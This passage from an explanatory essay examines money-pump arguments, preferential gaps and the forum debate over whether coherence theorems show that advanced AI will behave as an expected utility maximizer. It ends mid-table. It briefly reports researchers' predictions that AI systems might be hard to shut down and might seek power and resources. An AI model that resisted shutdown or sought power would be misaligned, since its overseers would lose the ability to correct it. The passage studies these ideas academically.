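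A is the egg, B is the album, and A− is the egg minus a dollar. The owner prefers A to A−, but has a preferential gap between A and B and another between B and A−. Since they have no preference at either node, they might swap A for B at node 1 and then B for A− at node 2. This strategy is dominated because they end up with the egg but a dollar poorer, when they knew from the start that they could keep both the egg and the dollar.

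The pump is non-forcing, because the owner could keep the egg at node 1, or the album at node 2, without going against any preference. An owner who tosses a fair coin at each node will keep the egg half the time, end up with the album a quarter of the time, and lose the dollar a quarter of the time. Gustafsson considers this a poor way to exploit someone, since the dealer may end up having only traded an album for an egg. But the coherence argument's first premise is only that an agent like this is *liable* to pursue a dominated strategy, and a one-in-four chance is enough for that. So the pump would support the premise if the owner had no reliable way to avoid the second swap.

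### Thornley's policy

Thornley proposes a policy under which the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An owner who has given up the egg will then refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. The policy doesn't restrict their choice at node 1. They will end up with either the egg or the album, and they don't prefer one to the other.

Someone with circular preferences could adopt a similar policy. In the forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, Dalcy imagines a pizza eater who looks ahead at the whole series of offers and refuses any trade that would complete the circle. But this eater has to refuse a slice they prefer to the one they have. The egg's owner never has to refuse a trade they prefer, because they don't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album.

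Thornley's proof that the policy never requires an agent to act against a preference assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and that it can use backward induction, which means predicting its later choices and taking them into account when making earlier ones. Suppose the agent can take A at node 1, or go on to node 2 and choose between B and C.

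1. If the agent goes on to node 2, it doesn't like both B and C less than A. Otherwise it would have foreseen this and taken A.
2. Suppose the policy does make it act against a preference at node 2. For example, it likes B less than A, so the policy tells it to choose C, but it prefers B to C.
3. Then it prefers A to B and B to C, so by transitivity it prefers A to C.
4. It therefore likes both B and C less than A, which contradicts step 1.

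Thornley says the proof is easy to extend to larger trees. One way is to show that if the policy permits an option, it also permits any option the agent prefers to it. Suppose the policy permitted C but not B, although the agent prefers B to C. Then the agent must have turned down something it prefers to B. By transitivity, it also prefers that thing to C, so the policy wouldn't have permitted C either. So as long as the policy permits at least one option, transitivity is enough to keep it from conflicting with the agent's preferences. The agent needs advance knowledge and backward induction only to avoid reaching a node where the policy permits no options.

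If the agent can always refuse a trade and keep what it has, it doesn't need even those. Suppose it accepts any trade for something it likes better, refuses any trade for something it likes less, and follows Thornley's policy when it has no preference. Then, whatever it is offered next, it will never hold anything it likes less than something it has given up or refused. This matters because Thornley later doubted the assumption that an AI knows its future trades. Without foresight, the agent can still miss a gain. It might refuse an album that it could later have swapped for the egg plus a dollar. Thornley's later Caprice Rule covers this kind of case when the agent knows the trades in advance.

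Foresight does matter when the agent can't keep what it has. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent passes up A because it expects to choose next between A+, a slightly improved A, and A−. It then finds it can choose only between A− and something even worse. It takes A−, a dominated outcome, though its preferences may be complete. Thornley blames the loss on the agent's false belief. Gustafsson also requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance, since losing money to someone who knows more than you needn't be a sign of irrationality.

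### Gustafsson's forcing money pump

Gustafsson agrees that the single-souring pump fails to exploit the owner, but uses it to derive a rule that another pump can exploit. He assumes that it's irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free. So an owner who makes both swaps has done something irrational, and he uses these principles to work out which swap was the mistake:

- *The Principle of Rational Decomposition.* If someone's series of choices is irrational, but their beliefs and preferences aren't, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
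- *Decision-Tree Separability.* Whether an option at a node is rational depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach from that node.
- *The Principle of Future-Choice Independence.* Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.

Rational Decomposition implies that at least one of the two swaps is irrational. At node 2, the owner can no longer get the egg back for free and has no preference between the two remaining options. Separability therefore implies that swapping the album back isn't irrational, so the irrational swap must be giving up the egg at node 1. Future-Choice Independence implies that giving up the egg is irrational even if the owner then keeps the album.

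Gustafsson calls the resulting rule Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. Suppose you can take X now, or go on to choose between a worse version of X and some Y that you don't prefer to that worse version. The rule requires you to take X now.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed a counterexample to Rational Decomposition. Suppose the owner is undecided between two complete rankings. One puts the album above the egg, and the other puts even the egg minus a dollar above the album. The owner trades the egg for the album, as the first ranking allows, wrongly expecting to keep it. They then pay to get the egg back, as the second ranking allows. Each swap seems defensible, but making both is a mistake on either ranking. Gustafsson replies that if no single choice is irrational, the irrationality of the series can't steer the owner away from it at any point. It's reasonable to expect such guidance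 from a theory meant to guide a person's choices. It matters less for predicting what a machine will do, because its designers could give it a rule that excludes the series as a whole.

An owner who obeys the precaution rule will keep the egg at node 1, which defeats the single-souring pump. Suppose, however, that the dealer announces up to four offers and will leave as soon as the owner accepts one:

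1. Keep the egg and pay a dollar.
2. Keep the egg and pay two dollars.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay a dollar.

An owner who refuses all four offers keeps the egg and pays nothing. Gustafsson calls this series of offers the Precaution Money Pump and works backward from the last one. At the fourth offer, the owner has no preference between the egg and the album minus a dollar, so they might take either. At the third, they can take the album or go on to the fourth, and the precaution rule requires them to take the album. The second offer is therefore a choice between the egg minus two dollars and the album, and they might take either. If they refuse the first offer, then, they might end up with the egg minus two dollars, and they can't reach any outcome they prefer to the egg minus one dollar. The precaution rule therefore requires them to pay the dollar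 at the first offer.

This pump is forcing, and Gustafsson adds that a dealer could extract a large sum by repeating the scheme with gradually smaller payments. He concludes that it's irrational to have preferential gaps, even for someone who will never meet such a dealer. He assumes "no rational luck", meaning that whether someone is rational can't depend on which situations they happen to face.

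One of Thornley's commenters found the precaution rule hard to believe. At the third offer, it tells the owner to take the album to avoid the risk of ending up with the album minus a dollar. But suppose that an owner who refused the offer would almost certainly keep the egg, with only one chance in a thousand of taking the album minus a dollar instead. The owner can't compare the egg with the album, so they presumably also can't compare the album with a gamble that almost certainly gives them the egg. If they were indifferent between the egg and the album, the small risk would be enough reason to take the album. The commenter suspected that the rule seems plausible only because people treat a preferential gap as if it were indifference.

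Gustafsson's answer, of sorts, is that he derived the rule from his principles without weighing any risks. The derivation doesn't use the owner's beliefs about what they will do later, so he applies the rule even to someone who is certain to keep the egg at the end. This answer is consistent, but it makes the conclusion less attractive. Someone who is sure they won't pay the dollar later has no obvious reason to pay a dollar now, so the example seems to me to count against at least one of the principles.

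### Why a prediction needs a different premise

Thornley rejects the principle of Decision-Tree Separability. Under his policy, an owner at node 2 refuses the egg minus a dollar because they earlier gave up the egg, which is now in a part of the tree they can't reach. Without Separability, Gustafsson can't show that giving up the egg at node 1 was the mistake, so he can't derive the precaution rule. In the four-offer pump, an owner who has refused the free album will also refuse the album minus a dollar and keep the egg, so nothing requires them to pay at the start.

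Thornley concludes that the policy makes an agent immune to this pump and every other money pump for Completeness. This is slightly too strong. Under the policy, the agent checks each offer only against options it has already turned down, and at the first offer the owner hasn't turned down anything. Suppose the owner expects to take the album at the third offer. They have no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so they might pay the dollar straight away without breaking the policy, and lose a dollar they could have kept. Under the policy, the owner doesn't have to pay, but they still can. They could rule out this loss by comparing whole series of choices, or just by comparing each offer with the egg they already have.

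Thornley rejects Separability mainly because the coherence argument is meant to predict what AI will do, whereas Gustafsson's principle is about what is rational. The argument therefore needs a predictive version of Separability: what advanced agents are disposed to choose at a node won't depend on parts of the tree they can no longer reach. That version is false if even one advanced agent follows Thornley's policy. An agent with incomplete preferences would have good reason to follow the policy, since doing so can save it money and never requires it to act against a preference.

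Gustafsson's own view of node 2 doesn't support this prediction. He holds that neither taking the egg minus a dollar nor keeping the album is irrational there, so by his standards an AI that always keeps the album does nothing wrong at that node. He acknowledges that someone can stick to a plan in this way without contradicting Separability, which conflicts only with the claim that rationality requires sticking to the plan.

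The appeal to "no rational luck" doesn't carry over to predictions either. If a single possible situation is enough to make some preferences irrational, it doesn't matter how rare that situation is. But a prediction that an AI will lose its preferential gaps because they have bad effects depends heavily on how often those effects occur. Gustafsson says his argument against circular preferences isn't meant to show that they are likely to have bad effects. His case against gaps is of the same kind, and by itself it gives little reason to expect a developer or a training process to remove them.

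### The case for ignoring lost options

The best defense of Separability is that an option you can no longer have is a sunk cost. At node 2 the owner can have the album or the egg minus a dollar. They could have kept the egg without losing a dollar, but nothing they do now will bring that option back, so Gustafsson asks why it should affect their choice. He adds that an owner who ends up a dollar poorer should regret giving up the egg, but has no reason to regret giving up the album, since they didn't prefer it to what they have now.

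A well-known example by the economist Mark Machina seems to show that options can matter even when they are no longer available. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but would rather toss a coin than simply choose. The coin comes up heads, for Abigail. The mother now prefers giving Abigail the treat to tossing again, although at the start she would have preferred a toss to giving it to Abigail. Her preference seems to depend on a part of the decision tree she has already passed. Gustafsson replies that she cares about fairness, and that Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it without one.

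The owner of the egg could try to say the same thing. Perhaps having the egg minus a dollar is a different, worse outcome when they could have had the egg for free. Gustafsson thinks it's rational to care about fairness for its own sake but not about having been money-pumped. He admits that this substantially restricts what someone can rationally want and departs from a purely formal approach to decision theory. The restriction doesn't help much in predicting how an AI will behave, because a system can care about its past choices whether or not it would be rational for a person to do so.

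Thornley's policy comes closest to what Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, on which you follow a plan you've adopted as long as you don't prefer to do something else. Gustafsson has stronger objections to the other ways of sticking to a plan. He thinks it's irrational to follow a plan that requires you to act against your present preferences. If you have to change your preferences to avoid a loss, he thinks the original preferences were at fault, and says that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments." Neither objection applies to the Conservative Approach, and his only objection to it is that it's hard to see what would be irrational about abandoning the plan. That seems right to me, and it leaves the agent free to follow the plan anyway.

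Under Separability, an agent can't treat an option as worse because of what it has passed up. Dalcy complained that this amounts to assuming that agents have no memory, but an agent can obey Separability and still use what it remembers to predict what will happen next. One reply to Dalcy in *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* defended the memoryless setting as a toy problem that illustrates the main issues. Another argued that Separability is wrong because an agent sometimes has to reject it to succeed.

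A standard example of this is Parfit's hitchhiker, which one of Thornley's commenters mentioned. Someone is stranded in the desert, and a driver who predicts people very well will take them to town only if the driver expects them to pay on arrival. Once in town, the hitchhiker has nothing to gain by paying. A hitchhiker who considers only the options still open won't pay, so the driver leaves them in the desert. To get the ride, the hitchhiker has to be someone who will pay despite preferring not to at the time, which is more than Thornley asks of the egg's owner. Anyone who builds agents to make deals has a reason to give them dispositions that conflict with Separability as a prediction of how agents behave.

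### When a gamble turns out badly

A commenter found a case in which Thornley's policy, as he first stated it, works badly. Suppose someone turns down a guaranteed $40 for a ticket with a 90% chance of paying $100. The ticket turns out to be worthless, and someone then offers them $39 for it. They should obviously accept, but they like $39 less than the $40 they turned down, so the policy forbids the trade. Read strictly, it also forbids keeping the ticket, since a worthless ticket is worse than $40 too. The policy therefore permits none of their options, although they knew about every offer in advance and chose sensibly. The case involves no preferential gaps, so the policy would work badly for an expected utility maximizer as well.

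Thornley accepted the point and restricted the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned the option down. The ticket holder has learned that the ticket lost, so they can take the $39. They end up with less than the $40 they could have had, but Thornley attributes this to bad luck and says it gives them no reason to change their preferences.

Taken literally, the repaired policy stops applying too easily. If the dealer tosses a coin between the two swaps, some uncertainty has been resolved, even if nothing depends on the coin, so the policy would no longer stop the owner from paying a dollar to get the egg back. In practice, some uncertainty is always being resolved, so the policy would hardly ever apply.

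The commenter had suggested a better order, in which the agent first eliminates the options its preferences rule out and then uses the original policy to choose among the rest. The ticket holder prefers $39 to a worthless ticket, so they take the money without needing the policy. The owner at node 2 has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so they follow the policy and keep the album, however many coins the dealer has tossed. This handles both cases, but it's only a sketch. Petersen later worked out a more formal rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, which applies to plans.

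### Memory and adversaries

The policy requires the agent to remember what it has turned down. One of Thornley's commenters urged him to account for the memory this uses and to ask whether the agent could put that memory to better use. An expected utility maximizer doesn't need this record because it can compare its current options by their expected utilities.

The record needn't be very long. An owner who has turned down the egg doesn't also have to remember turning down the egg minus a dollar, because anything worse than the egg minus a dollar is also worse than the egg. If the owner deals in ten kinds of things, with gaps between the kinds but a clear ranking within each, ten entries are enough. (Some critics think that as the record grows, the agent will come to act as if its preferences were complete, which is a different objection from cost.)

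Planning may be a bigger burden than memory. If Separability holds, an agent can use dynamic programming, which means working backward from the end of the tree and deciding once what to do at each node, however it gets there. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, points out that an agent that gives up separability has to give up this method too. Jaffray was writing about agents that depart from expected utility in how they handle uncertainty, and proposed ways for them to stick to a plan that prevent money pumps and other dominated choices while keeping the computation manageable. For Thornley's policy, a simpler remedy is to treat the list of refusals as part of the agent's current situation. The agent can then still use dynamic programming, though with more situations to consider.

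Complete preferences might also require a lot of resources. Another commenter suggested that a highly intelligent system might need too much computation to work out a preference between every pair of options, and so would tolerate some or even many gaps. Gustafsson's reply is that an agent with complete preferences needs only a procedure for ranking two options when it compares them, just as a calculator doesn't need to store the sum of every pair of numbers. That answers the worry about storage, but running the procedure could still take a lot of computation if the options are complicated. Nobody in the exchange tried to estimate the resources that complete or incomplete preferences would require, so the objection about resources doesn't clearly favor complete preferences.

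The commenter who raised the resources needed for memory also expected Thornley's argument to fail when an adversary controls the agent's options, since a sheep can't turn down being eaten by a wolf. But complete preferences wouldn't save the sheep either. If an adversary can remove the option of keeping the egg without paying, and leave only the egg minus one dollar or the egg minus two, the owner will lose at least a dollar whether or not they can compare eggs with albums. The objection would support Completeness only if the adversary could take something from an agent with gaps in its preferences that it couldn't take from an otherwise similar agent without them.

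Adversaries who can only propose trades don't seem to have this power over an agent that can refuse them. They can choose the order of the offers, which may influence whether the owner ends up with the egg or the album. But the owner prefers neither to the other, so this isn't a loss by the owner's own standards. The policy also stops the dealer from charging the owner a dollar to go back.

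## Do the forum critics' own theorems rescue the claim?

If an agent with a preferential gap can avoid dominated strategies, no theorem can show that every agent not representable as an expected utility maximizer is liable to pursue them. One commenter complained that Thornley had shown only that this claim was unproven, not that it was false. Thornley replied that he thought it was provably false, and offered an agent with incomplete preferences that follows his policy as a counterexample. The policy needed repairs, but the agent that cares first about lives and uses money only to break ties is a counterexample without any special policy. So a true theorem needs stronger assumptions about the agent or a weaker conclusion. Thornley's critics tried both, though many began by objecting to his title.

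### What counts as a coherence theorem

Jaime Sevilla asked how the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem could fail to be a coherence theorem. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the post's title straightforwardly wrong, saying that the cited results are real theorems and clearly bear on whether agents are coherent. He asked whose definition of "coherence theorem" Thornley was using, since a web search had turned up only Thornley's post. Thornley answered with eight quotations from earlier writers, but said the word didn't matter, because the first premise of the coherence argument would be false even if people called von Neumann and Morgenstern's result a coherence theorem.

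Another critic preferred Yudkowsky's looser formula, in which a coherence theorem shows that anyone who avoids some self-defeating behavior, X, can be seen as having some kind of consistency, Y. Thornley replied that whatever X and Y are, either no such theorem exists or the theorem can't support the argument. For example, X could be accepting bets that guarantee a loss, and Y could be having degrees of belief that obey the rules of probability. The result is the Dutch book theorem, which is true but allows the owner of the egg and the album to have a preferential gap.

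The critic thought this was fine, because the definition of a term shouldn't guarantee that every argument using it works. That's a reasonable view about the term, but the coherence argument still needs a first premise that is true and strong enough to support its conclusion. David Johnston suggested that a title like "You don't need to maximise utility to avoid domination" would have caused less confusion, and it would also have described the post better.

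### Shah's theorem

Rohin Shah, who had argued in 2018 that coherence arguments don't entail goal-directed behavior, gave the most detailed reply. Thornley had written that theorems, unlike money-pump arguments, need no substantive assumptions. Shah objected that theorems typically have the form "Suppose X, then Y", where X is an assumption. He also wrote out a money-pump argument as a theorem to show that this could be done.

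Suppose there are finitely many possible worlds and, for any two worlds w and v, there is a definite amount, pay(w, v), that an agent in w would pay to switch to v. If the amount is negative, someone would have to pay the agent to switch. A money pump is a sequence of worlds that ends where it began and along which the agent's payments add up to more than zero.

*Theorem.* Suppose nobody can money-pump the agent. Then for any three worlds, if pay(w₁, w₂) > 0 and pay(w₂, w₃) > 0, then pay(w₃, w₁) < 0.

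*Proof.* Suppose the first two amounts are positive and the third is zero or more. Then the agent can go from w₁ to w₂ to w₃ and back to w₁, paying a positive total. This is a money pump, which contradicts the assumption.

So if the pizza eater will pay a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple and another to swap pineapple for onion, they will want to be paid to swap onion for mushroom. If they would make that last swap for free, they could lose two pennies each time they repeated the three swaps.

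Thornley accepted that this is a theorem, but not that it relies on an assumption in the way a money-pump argument does. "Suppose James is a bachelor. Then James is unmarried" is true whether or not James is a bachelor, so someone who asserts it isn't assuming anything about James. The distinction matters little, because one can turn any argument into a theorem by moving its assumptions into the "suppose" part, and anyone who applies the theorem to AI then has to show that AI systems satisfy those assumptions.

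His more important answer was that Shah had shown only that the agent's preferences are acyclic. The theorem doesn't imply that the agent would pay anything to go directly from w₁ to w₃, as Transitivity would require, or that the agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility.

Shah listed Completeness among the theorem's assumptions, because the agent has an amount for every pair of worlds. In fact, the theorem allows preferential gaps. Suppose the owner of the egg wants $5 to swap it for the album, and would also want $5 to swap the album for the egg. Both amounts are −5, and nobody can pump the owner, because a round trip would cost the dealer $10. But if the dealer adds a dollar to either side, the owner still won't swap, which is how someone with a preferential gap might behave. (One could also say that the owner prefers whichever thing they have, but then their preferences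 change with each trade.)

To get a utility function from Shah's set-up, one has to assume that this spread between buying and selling prices is zero, so that pay(v, w) = −pay(w, v). Then the total payment for going around three worlds in one direction is minus the total for going around them in the other. Neither total can be positive, because that would be a money pump, so both must be zero. So pay(w₁, w₃) = pay(w₁, w₂) + pay(w₂, w₃), and one can assign each world w a utility u(w) such that pay(w, v) = u(v) − u(w).

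The assumption of no spread therefore takes the place of Completeness, and the ban on money pumps doesn't imply that assumption. The ban only stops the agent from paying, on balance, to switch from one outcome to another and back. Even with no spread, the theorem covers only choices between outcomes that are certain, so it leads to a utility function but not to *expected* utility.

### What Shah and Thornley agreed on

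After two days of replies, Shah and Thornley agreed on nearly all of the substance. Shah accepted that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, although he found that sense "pretty weird". Thornley accepted Shah's alternative, that an agent with complete preferences that doesn't pursue dominated strategies must be representable as maximizing expected utility. They also agreed that an argument for AI risk can't rest on coherence theorems alone, because it also requires a reason to expect the AI to have goals. Shah thought there were plausible reasons of that kind.

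The alternative they agreed on still isn't quite true, because the agent that puts lives before money meets both conditions but violates Continuity. If we also assume Continuity, Gustafsson's money pumps for Transitivity and Independence would support the statement, given his principles about choice. It would then be a reasonable version of the first premise for agents with complete preferences, but it wouldn't apply to the owner of the egg.

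They still disagreed about whether other people had made a mistake. Shah thought it unreasonable to fault an English description of a theorem just because it leaves out an assumption. Mathematicians often put important assumptions into the definition of a variable, as he had done with his payments, and a writer has to choose which ones the audience needs to know. He would have had more sympathy for a post that asked researchers to highlight Completeness. He himself would have advised them to highlight, or argue for, the assumption that the AI has preferences at all.

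Thornley replied that the mathematics isn't hard to put into English here. People who had the complete class theorem in mind could have written that the agent has "complete, transitive preferences", and they probably wouldn't have cited Cox or Savage as well. His reply seems right. Leaving out an assumption does little harm when every reader would grant it, but many specialists deny that rationality requires Completeness. The omission also misled careful users of the argument, such as Katja Grace, who assumed that the pressure for coherence would close preferential gaps.

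Shah also denied that the criticism was new. In a section of his 2018 post, he had argued that no coherence argument requires an agent to have preferences, and he considered this the same point as Thornley's doubts about Completeness. Thornley thought the section was good, but he hadn't seen anyone state that the supposed theorems don't exist. Readers could have worked this out from what Shah and Wentworth had written, since both had described agents with incomplete preferences that avoid dominated strategies, but nothing in the thread shows that anyone had.

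### Did anyone make the claim?

Habryka compared Thornley's post to an imaginary one called "There are no voting impossibility theorems". The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three candidates, no method of combining voters' rankings into a single ranking can meet a short list of fairness conditions. The imaginary author defines an impossibility theorem as one that applies to every voting system, points out that Arrow's doesn't, and accuses everyone who has used the phrase of making an error. Habryka thought people who work on voting would be justifiably annoyed.

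Nuño Sempere replied that the imaginary author would have a point. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to approval voting, in which people mark every candidate they find acceptable, and Sempere thought it also doesn't apply to methods that choose the winner partly by chance. If someone cited the theorem to show that important elections must be badly flawed, it would be reasonable to ask about these methods. Habryka answered that he had chosen the example because he thinks the voting theorems do have such holes. But he thought it unproductive to point out a hole by denying that the theorems exist and accusing everyone who cites them. The comparison is therefore a criticism of Thornley's title and tone. Whether Thornley's accusation was fair depends on what people had written.

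Habryka was confident that almost none of the people Thornley cited took these arguments as proof that every sufficiently advanced AI will choose as if maximizing expected utility. He found it trivially easy to imagine an extremely powerful AI that satisfies the axioms except in one tiny case that will never come up. Thornley apologized for being unclear and said he was denying a weaker claim, that every agent that can't be represented as an expected utility maximizer will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation.

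Habryka's imagined AI isn't a counterexample to the weaker claim. As another commenter explained, someone powerful enough to steer the world into the right situation could still exploit that AI, whereas Thornley's agent isn't exploitable even in principle.

The appendix to Thornley's post quotes fourteen works, and most of the quotations make the weaker claim or something close to it. Omohundro's 2007 paper states that to avoid vulnerabilities, an agent must choose by maximizing expected utility. Yudkowsky wrote in his essay that if some behavior doesn't fit expected utility, there should be a way to show that it "corresponds to a dominated strategy somehow." Shah's own 2018 post says that anyone who departs from the theory "must be executing a dominated strategy." Habryka pointed to a parenthesis in which Grace adds that the situations where an agent loses out may never arise, but the weaker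 claim already allows for that.

Two of the quotations fit Thornley's description less well. Arbital's definition requires only some penalty for some inconsistency, which is loose enough to cover theorems that do exist. *Money-pumping: the axiomatic approach*, a post, says that money pumps endanger people "only to the extent" that they depart from the axioms. Taken literally, this means that the axioms protect agents that satisfy them, not that every agent that violates them is in danger. But the post adds that using other decision theories is bad for your wealth.

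Habryka was largely right about the stronger claim. The closest quotation comes from *AGI will have learnt utility functions*, which reports the view that utility maximizers are inevitable and says that coherence results support it. In the same thread, Lauro Langosco gave what he called the standard prediction, that AI systems will be coherent enough in practice that people can't rely on their incoherence to shut them down. This prediction is more modest than inevitability. It also needs some reason to think that avoiding losses makes a system harder to shut down, which the weaker claim was supposed to help provide.

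Habryka also found Completeness quite reasonable. He urged Thornley to describe a concrete situation in which a highly intelligent, powerful and economically useful system has incomplete preferences and this doesn't seem dumb. Sempere suggested a system that learns to imitate human values and picks up their gaps, and another trained to recognize unfamiliar situations and do nothing in them. In those situations, the second system sticks with the default whatever else it could have, like an owner of the egg or the album who won't swap either for the other.

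Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, went further and called Completeness "crazy". Real agents have limited resources and use some of them for every bit of information they process, so he thinks none of them has complete preferences. Habryka fully agreed, and added that no real agent is a perfect Bayesian reasoner either. If they're right, Completeness can still be a useful idealization, but we can't assume that a system has complete preferences just because it is powerful.

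Trying to achieve Completeness may even make things worse. Johnston pointed out that closing some gaps might take a hundred times as much thought, and that an agent that closes them all arbitrarily could end up with intransitive preferences. Another commenter noted that this could expose the agent to money pumps it was safe from before.

### Passing up free money

Yudkowsky joined the discussion on LessWrong. He offered to supply the missing axiom by swapping goods the agent couldn't compare, and he brought up the rock. He also complained that Thornley didn't seem to realize that representation theorems and coherence theorems are different, and said it mattered whether an agent is dominated, not whether it is representable. Thornley answered that anyone predicting that AI will be, or will look like, an expected utility maximizer has to care about representability.

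Yudkowsky then asked for an example of agent behavior that is incoherent yet not dominated. Another commenter thought Thornley had sketched a proof that such agents are possible, and thought they might be worth studying. Yudkowsky replied that things are also dominated "when they forego free money". He had made a similar point in an earlier published discussion with Richard Ngo, where he suggested the exercise of taking an agent whose choices don't fit expected utility and finding a way to pump money from it or offer it money it would pass up.

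He is right about what domination means. Someone who ends up with the egg, when they could have had the egg and a dollar, has chosen a dominated strategy even though nobody took anything from them. An agent with preferential gaps can make this mistake. Suppose the dealer announces that they'll pay anyone $1 to swap the egg for the album, and another $1 to swap back. An owner who wants $5 for either swap, and considers only one swap at a time, will refuse the first and miss out on $2.

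Thornley had mentioned a similar problem in a footnote to his post. Wentworth had proposed that an agent with incomplete preferences should trade only for things it strictly prefers to what it has. In the single-sweetening money pump, such an agent can trade A for B and then B for a slightly better A, but it keeps the original A and misses the improvement. Thornley's own policy, as he first stated it, doesn't prevent this loss either.

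Complete preferences don't by themselves prevent an owner from missing out on money. Suppose another owner values the egg at exactly $5 more than the album, with no gap. The dealer offers $1 to swap the egg for the album and will then swap it back for free. If this owner considers only one swap at a time, they too will refuse the first swap and miss out on a dollar. Both owners need to consider the whole series of offers. The owner with the gap can then see that making both swaps leads to the egg and $2, which they prefer to the egg alone. So Yudkowsky's remark is a good reason for an agent to compare whole plans, but an agent with incomplete preferences can do that.

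The commenter who had wanted to study such agents also argued that someone who can't compare an apple with a banana can still trade the apple for a banana and $10,000. If they accept $10,000 but refuse $9,999, this needn't reveal a hidden utility for the banana, because they might also want a lot of money to swap back. Participants twice asked Yudkowsky how the agent in Thornley's post was dominated, and got no answer in the thread.

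### A theorem without Completeness

One commenter proposed a "coherence conjecture" that drops Completeness. It represents an agent's transitive but incomplete preferences with a family of utility functions. The agent prefers X to Y when every function in the family ranks X higher, and has a preferential gap between them when the functions disagree. According to the conjecture, the agent behaves as if it picked one of the functions at random before a series of choices and then followed it throughout.

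The owner of the egg might have two utility functions, one that puts the album well above the egg and one that puts even the egg minus a dollar above the album. If they randomly pick the first, they swap the egg for the album and keep it, and if they pick the second, they keep the egg. They would end up with the egg minus a dollar only if they switched from the first function to the second after getting the album. Thornley thought the conjecture sounded good and said it roughly matched a theorem in an existing paper.

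The conjecture needs some adjustment. Suppose the options are again (4, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 3), but the numbers are now an option's utilities on the agent's two functions. (3, 3) doesn't come first on either function, but neither of the other options beats it on both, so the agent can choose it without choosing a dominated option. It does come first on the average of the two functions, so the die needs to include weighted averages. If (1, 1) replaces (3, 3), it doesn't come first on any weighted average. The conjecture then fails unless the agent can toss a coin between the other two options, because without the coin toss nothing available beats (1, 1) on both functions.

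The proof of the complete class theorem carries over, with utility functions in place of states of the world, if averages and coin tosses are allowed and the numbers of options and utility functions are finite. The result is a real but weaker coherence theorem for agents that satisfy the axioms other than Completeness, and it doesn't show that they must satisfy Completeness too. If such an agent avoids dominated strategies, its plan for any one series of choices is one that some expected utility maximizer could have chosen. But the agent can randomize again before the next series, so its choices across many series needn't fit any single utility function. An advocate of the coherence argument could reply that an agent that plans its whole existence in advance faces only one series.

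People have kept looking for stronger results. "Let's look for coherence theorems" appeared on May 7, 2023, and the AI Alignment Forum lists a later post by Wentworth and David Lorell, "A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem". It helps to check first how a proposed theorem describes the agent. If it starts by giving every outcome a numerical value, as Wald's theorem does, it has assumed Completeness. If it starts from something weaker, such as Shah's payments, one still has to check whether an agent with a gap between the egg and the album satisfies all its assumptions.

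### The argument without a theorem

Some defenders of the coherence argument didn't think it needed a theorem. One commenter suggested that expected utility maximizers are a simple, natural subset of all possible agents. People can always make a maximizer more complicated by adding a preference gap about something trivial, and they can probably always fill in an agent's existing gaps. So someone who tries to build or evolve the most powerful agent they can, without understanding agents very precisely, will probably get something very close to a maximizer.

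Thornley said this could well be right. He mainly wanted to reject the idea that if people succeed in building a powerful agent that isn't a maximizer, the theorems and money pumps make it likely to turn into one. Rejecting that idea leaves open which kind of agent people are likely to build. The commenter also thought that an agent with one trivial gap was barely different from a maximizer. Thornley agreed, but pointed out that an agent can have any number of gaps and still avoid dominated strategies, and that one with many gaps might behave quite differently from a maximizer.

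Other defenders argue from the observer's point of view. They say that if you can't find a way to extract resources from a system, it is at least as coherent as you are, and that the more coherent it is, the more it will look to you like a utility maximizer. But a system can be impossible to exploit without looking like a maximizer. The egg's owner might refuse one day to swap the egg for the album and a dollar, and on another day, when they have the album, refuse to swap it for the egg and a dollar. Nobody has taken anything from them, but no fixed utility function that values a dollar fits both refusals.

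Johnston thought that people in AI safety needed a different kind of theorem. They care about which AI systems will be successful, in roughly the sense of evolutionary fitness, and whether those systems will seek power and resources. A theorem showing that successful systems seek power and resources would be useful even if those systems weren't strictly expected utility maximizers. In his view, a number of people had treated theorems that derive utility functions from rationality as if they implied this.

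## Would such an agent gain by completing its preferences?

An agent that never suffers a sure loss may still pass up improvements. In June 2023 two AI alignment researchers, John Wentworth and David Lorell, argued in "Why Not Subagents?" that an agent with preferential gaps will do this unless it commits to acting as if some of the gaps weren't there. They credited the argument to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Wentworth had previously defended such agents in his 2019 post "Why Subagents?" If the new argument works, an agent like the owner of the egg and the album is possible but may not last, because it would make itself more like an expected utility maximizer if it could bind its own future choices.

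### A committee with vetoes

The agent in "Why Subagents?" prefers a pizza with either pepperoni or mushrooms to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings to just one. It won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. Wentworth described this agent as a committee of two. One member cares only about having pepperoni, the other only about having mushrooms, and each vetoes any change that leaves them worse off. The pepperoni member therefore lets mushrooms be added to a pepperoni pizza but vetoes replacing the pepperoni with mushrooms.

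With enough members, a committee like this can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as those preferences aren't circular. An agent with complete preferences needs only one member, but Wentworth thought many real systems need more than one. Financial markets are very hard to exploit, but he argued that a market needn't have a utility function, because the trades it will make depend on how wealth is divided among the traders, who never spontaneously decide to redistribute it. He guessed that people, too, behave more like committees than single maximizers.

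The committee describes an agent's preferences, and the agent need not contain smaller agents. The description also leaves some choices open. When a reader asked what the agent would do if it had no pizza and had to pick pepperoni or mushrooms, Wentworth answered that its preferences don't settle this. More importantly, the 2019 post covered only choices whose outcomes were certain, while the argument that changed his mind depends on the committee not knowing which pizza it will have.

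### A contract about pizza

In this example, the two members, John and David, share one pizza, which can have mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy. The utilities and probabilities below are only illustrative.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

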